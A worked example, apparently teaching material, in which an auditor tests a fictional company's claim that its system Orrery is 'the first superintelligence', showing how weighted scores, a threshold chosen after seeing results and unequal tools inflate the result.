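Suppose a fictional company called Northlight advertises its system, Orrery, as "the first superintelligence". Northlight defines superintelligence as a weighted score of at least 85 across five fields. A field's score is the percentage of tasks on which judges prefer Orrery's work to that of a team of three experts. An advertising regulator asks an auditor whether the evidence supports the claim.

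| Field | Northlight's weight | Northlight's test | Retest with equal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 40% | 96 | 78 |
| Engineering | 30% | 92 | 74 |
| Law and finance | 20% | 90 | 71 |
| Negotiation | 5% | 58 | 52 |
| Spotting its own mistakes | 5% | 41 | 40 |
| Score with Northlight's weights | | 89 | 72 |
| Score with equal weights | | 75 | 63 |

The auditor's page reads as follows.

| Step | Finding |
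|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Northlight may go on advertising Orrery as a superintelligence. |
| Tasks and comparison group | 400 tasks per field, none longer than a day. Northlight chose the threshold of 85 after seeing its first results. It tested no physical work and no group larger than three. |
| Reasons for the weights | "Strategic importance" for research. No reason for giving 5 per cent to spotting mistakes. |
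| Full profile | Strong in three fields, middling in one, poor in one. The margin of error is at most 5 points per field. |
| Rival weights | On Northlight's own test, Orrery passes only if the two weak fields together get less than about 19 per cent of the weight. |
| Rival conditions | Orrery could search the web and run programs, and the experts could not. With the same tools for both, no field reaches 85, so no set of weights can rescue the claim. |
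| Validity | A laboratory gave Orrery 12 research projects of a month each and would have used the results of four. The "research" score covers short problems only. |
| Verdict | Unsupported, even by Northlight's own definition. |
| What would change it | At least 85 in every field, on new tasks that include month-long projects, with equal tools and against large organisations as well as small teams. |

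The last row sets a higher bar than Northlight's own, and the company might object to that. The bar is higher because the auditor thinks buyers will take "superintelligence" to mean more than beating three people in a day. Northlight could challenge that judgement with a survey, but the verdict wouldn't change, because Orrery misses the company's bar too.

A safety agency reading the same page must instead decide whether to inspect Orrery. Its rule, published a year earlier, is to inspect any system that beats expert teams on more than half of engineering tasks, because such a system might help to build a more capable successor. Orrery wins 74 per cent of them in the retest, so the agency should send its inspectors. Northlight should also change its advertisement.
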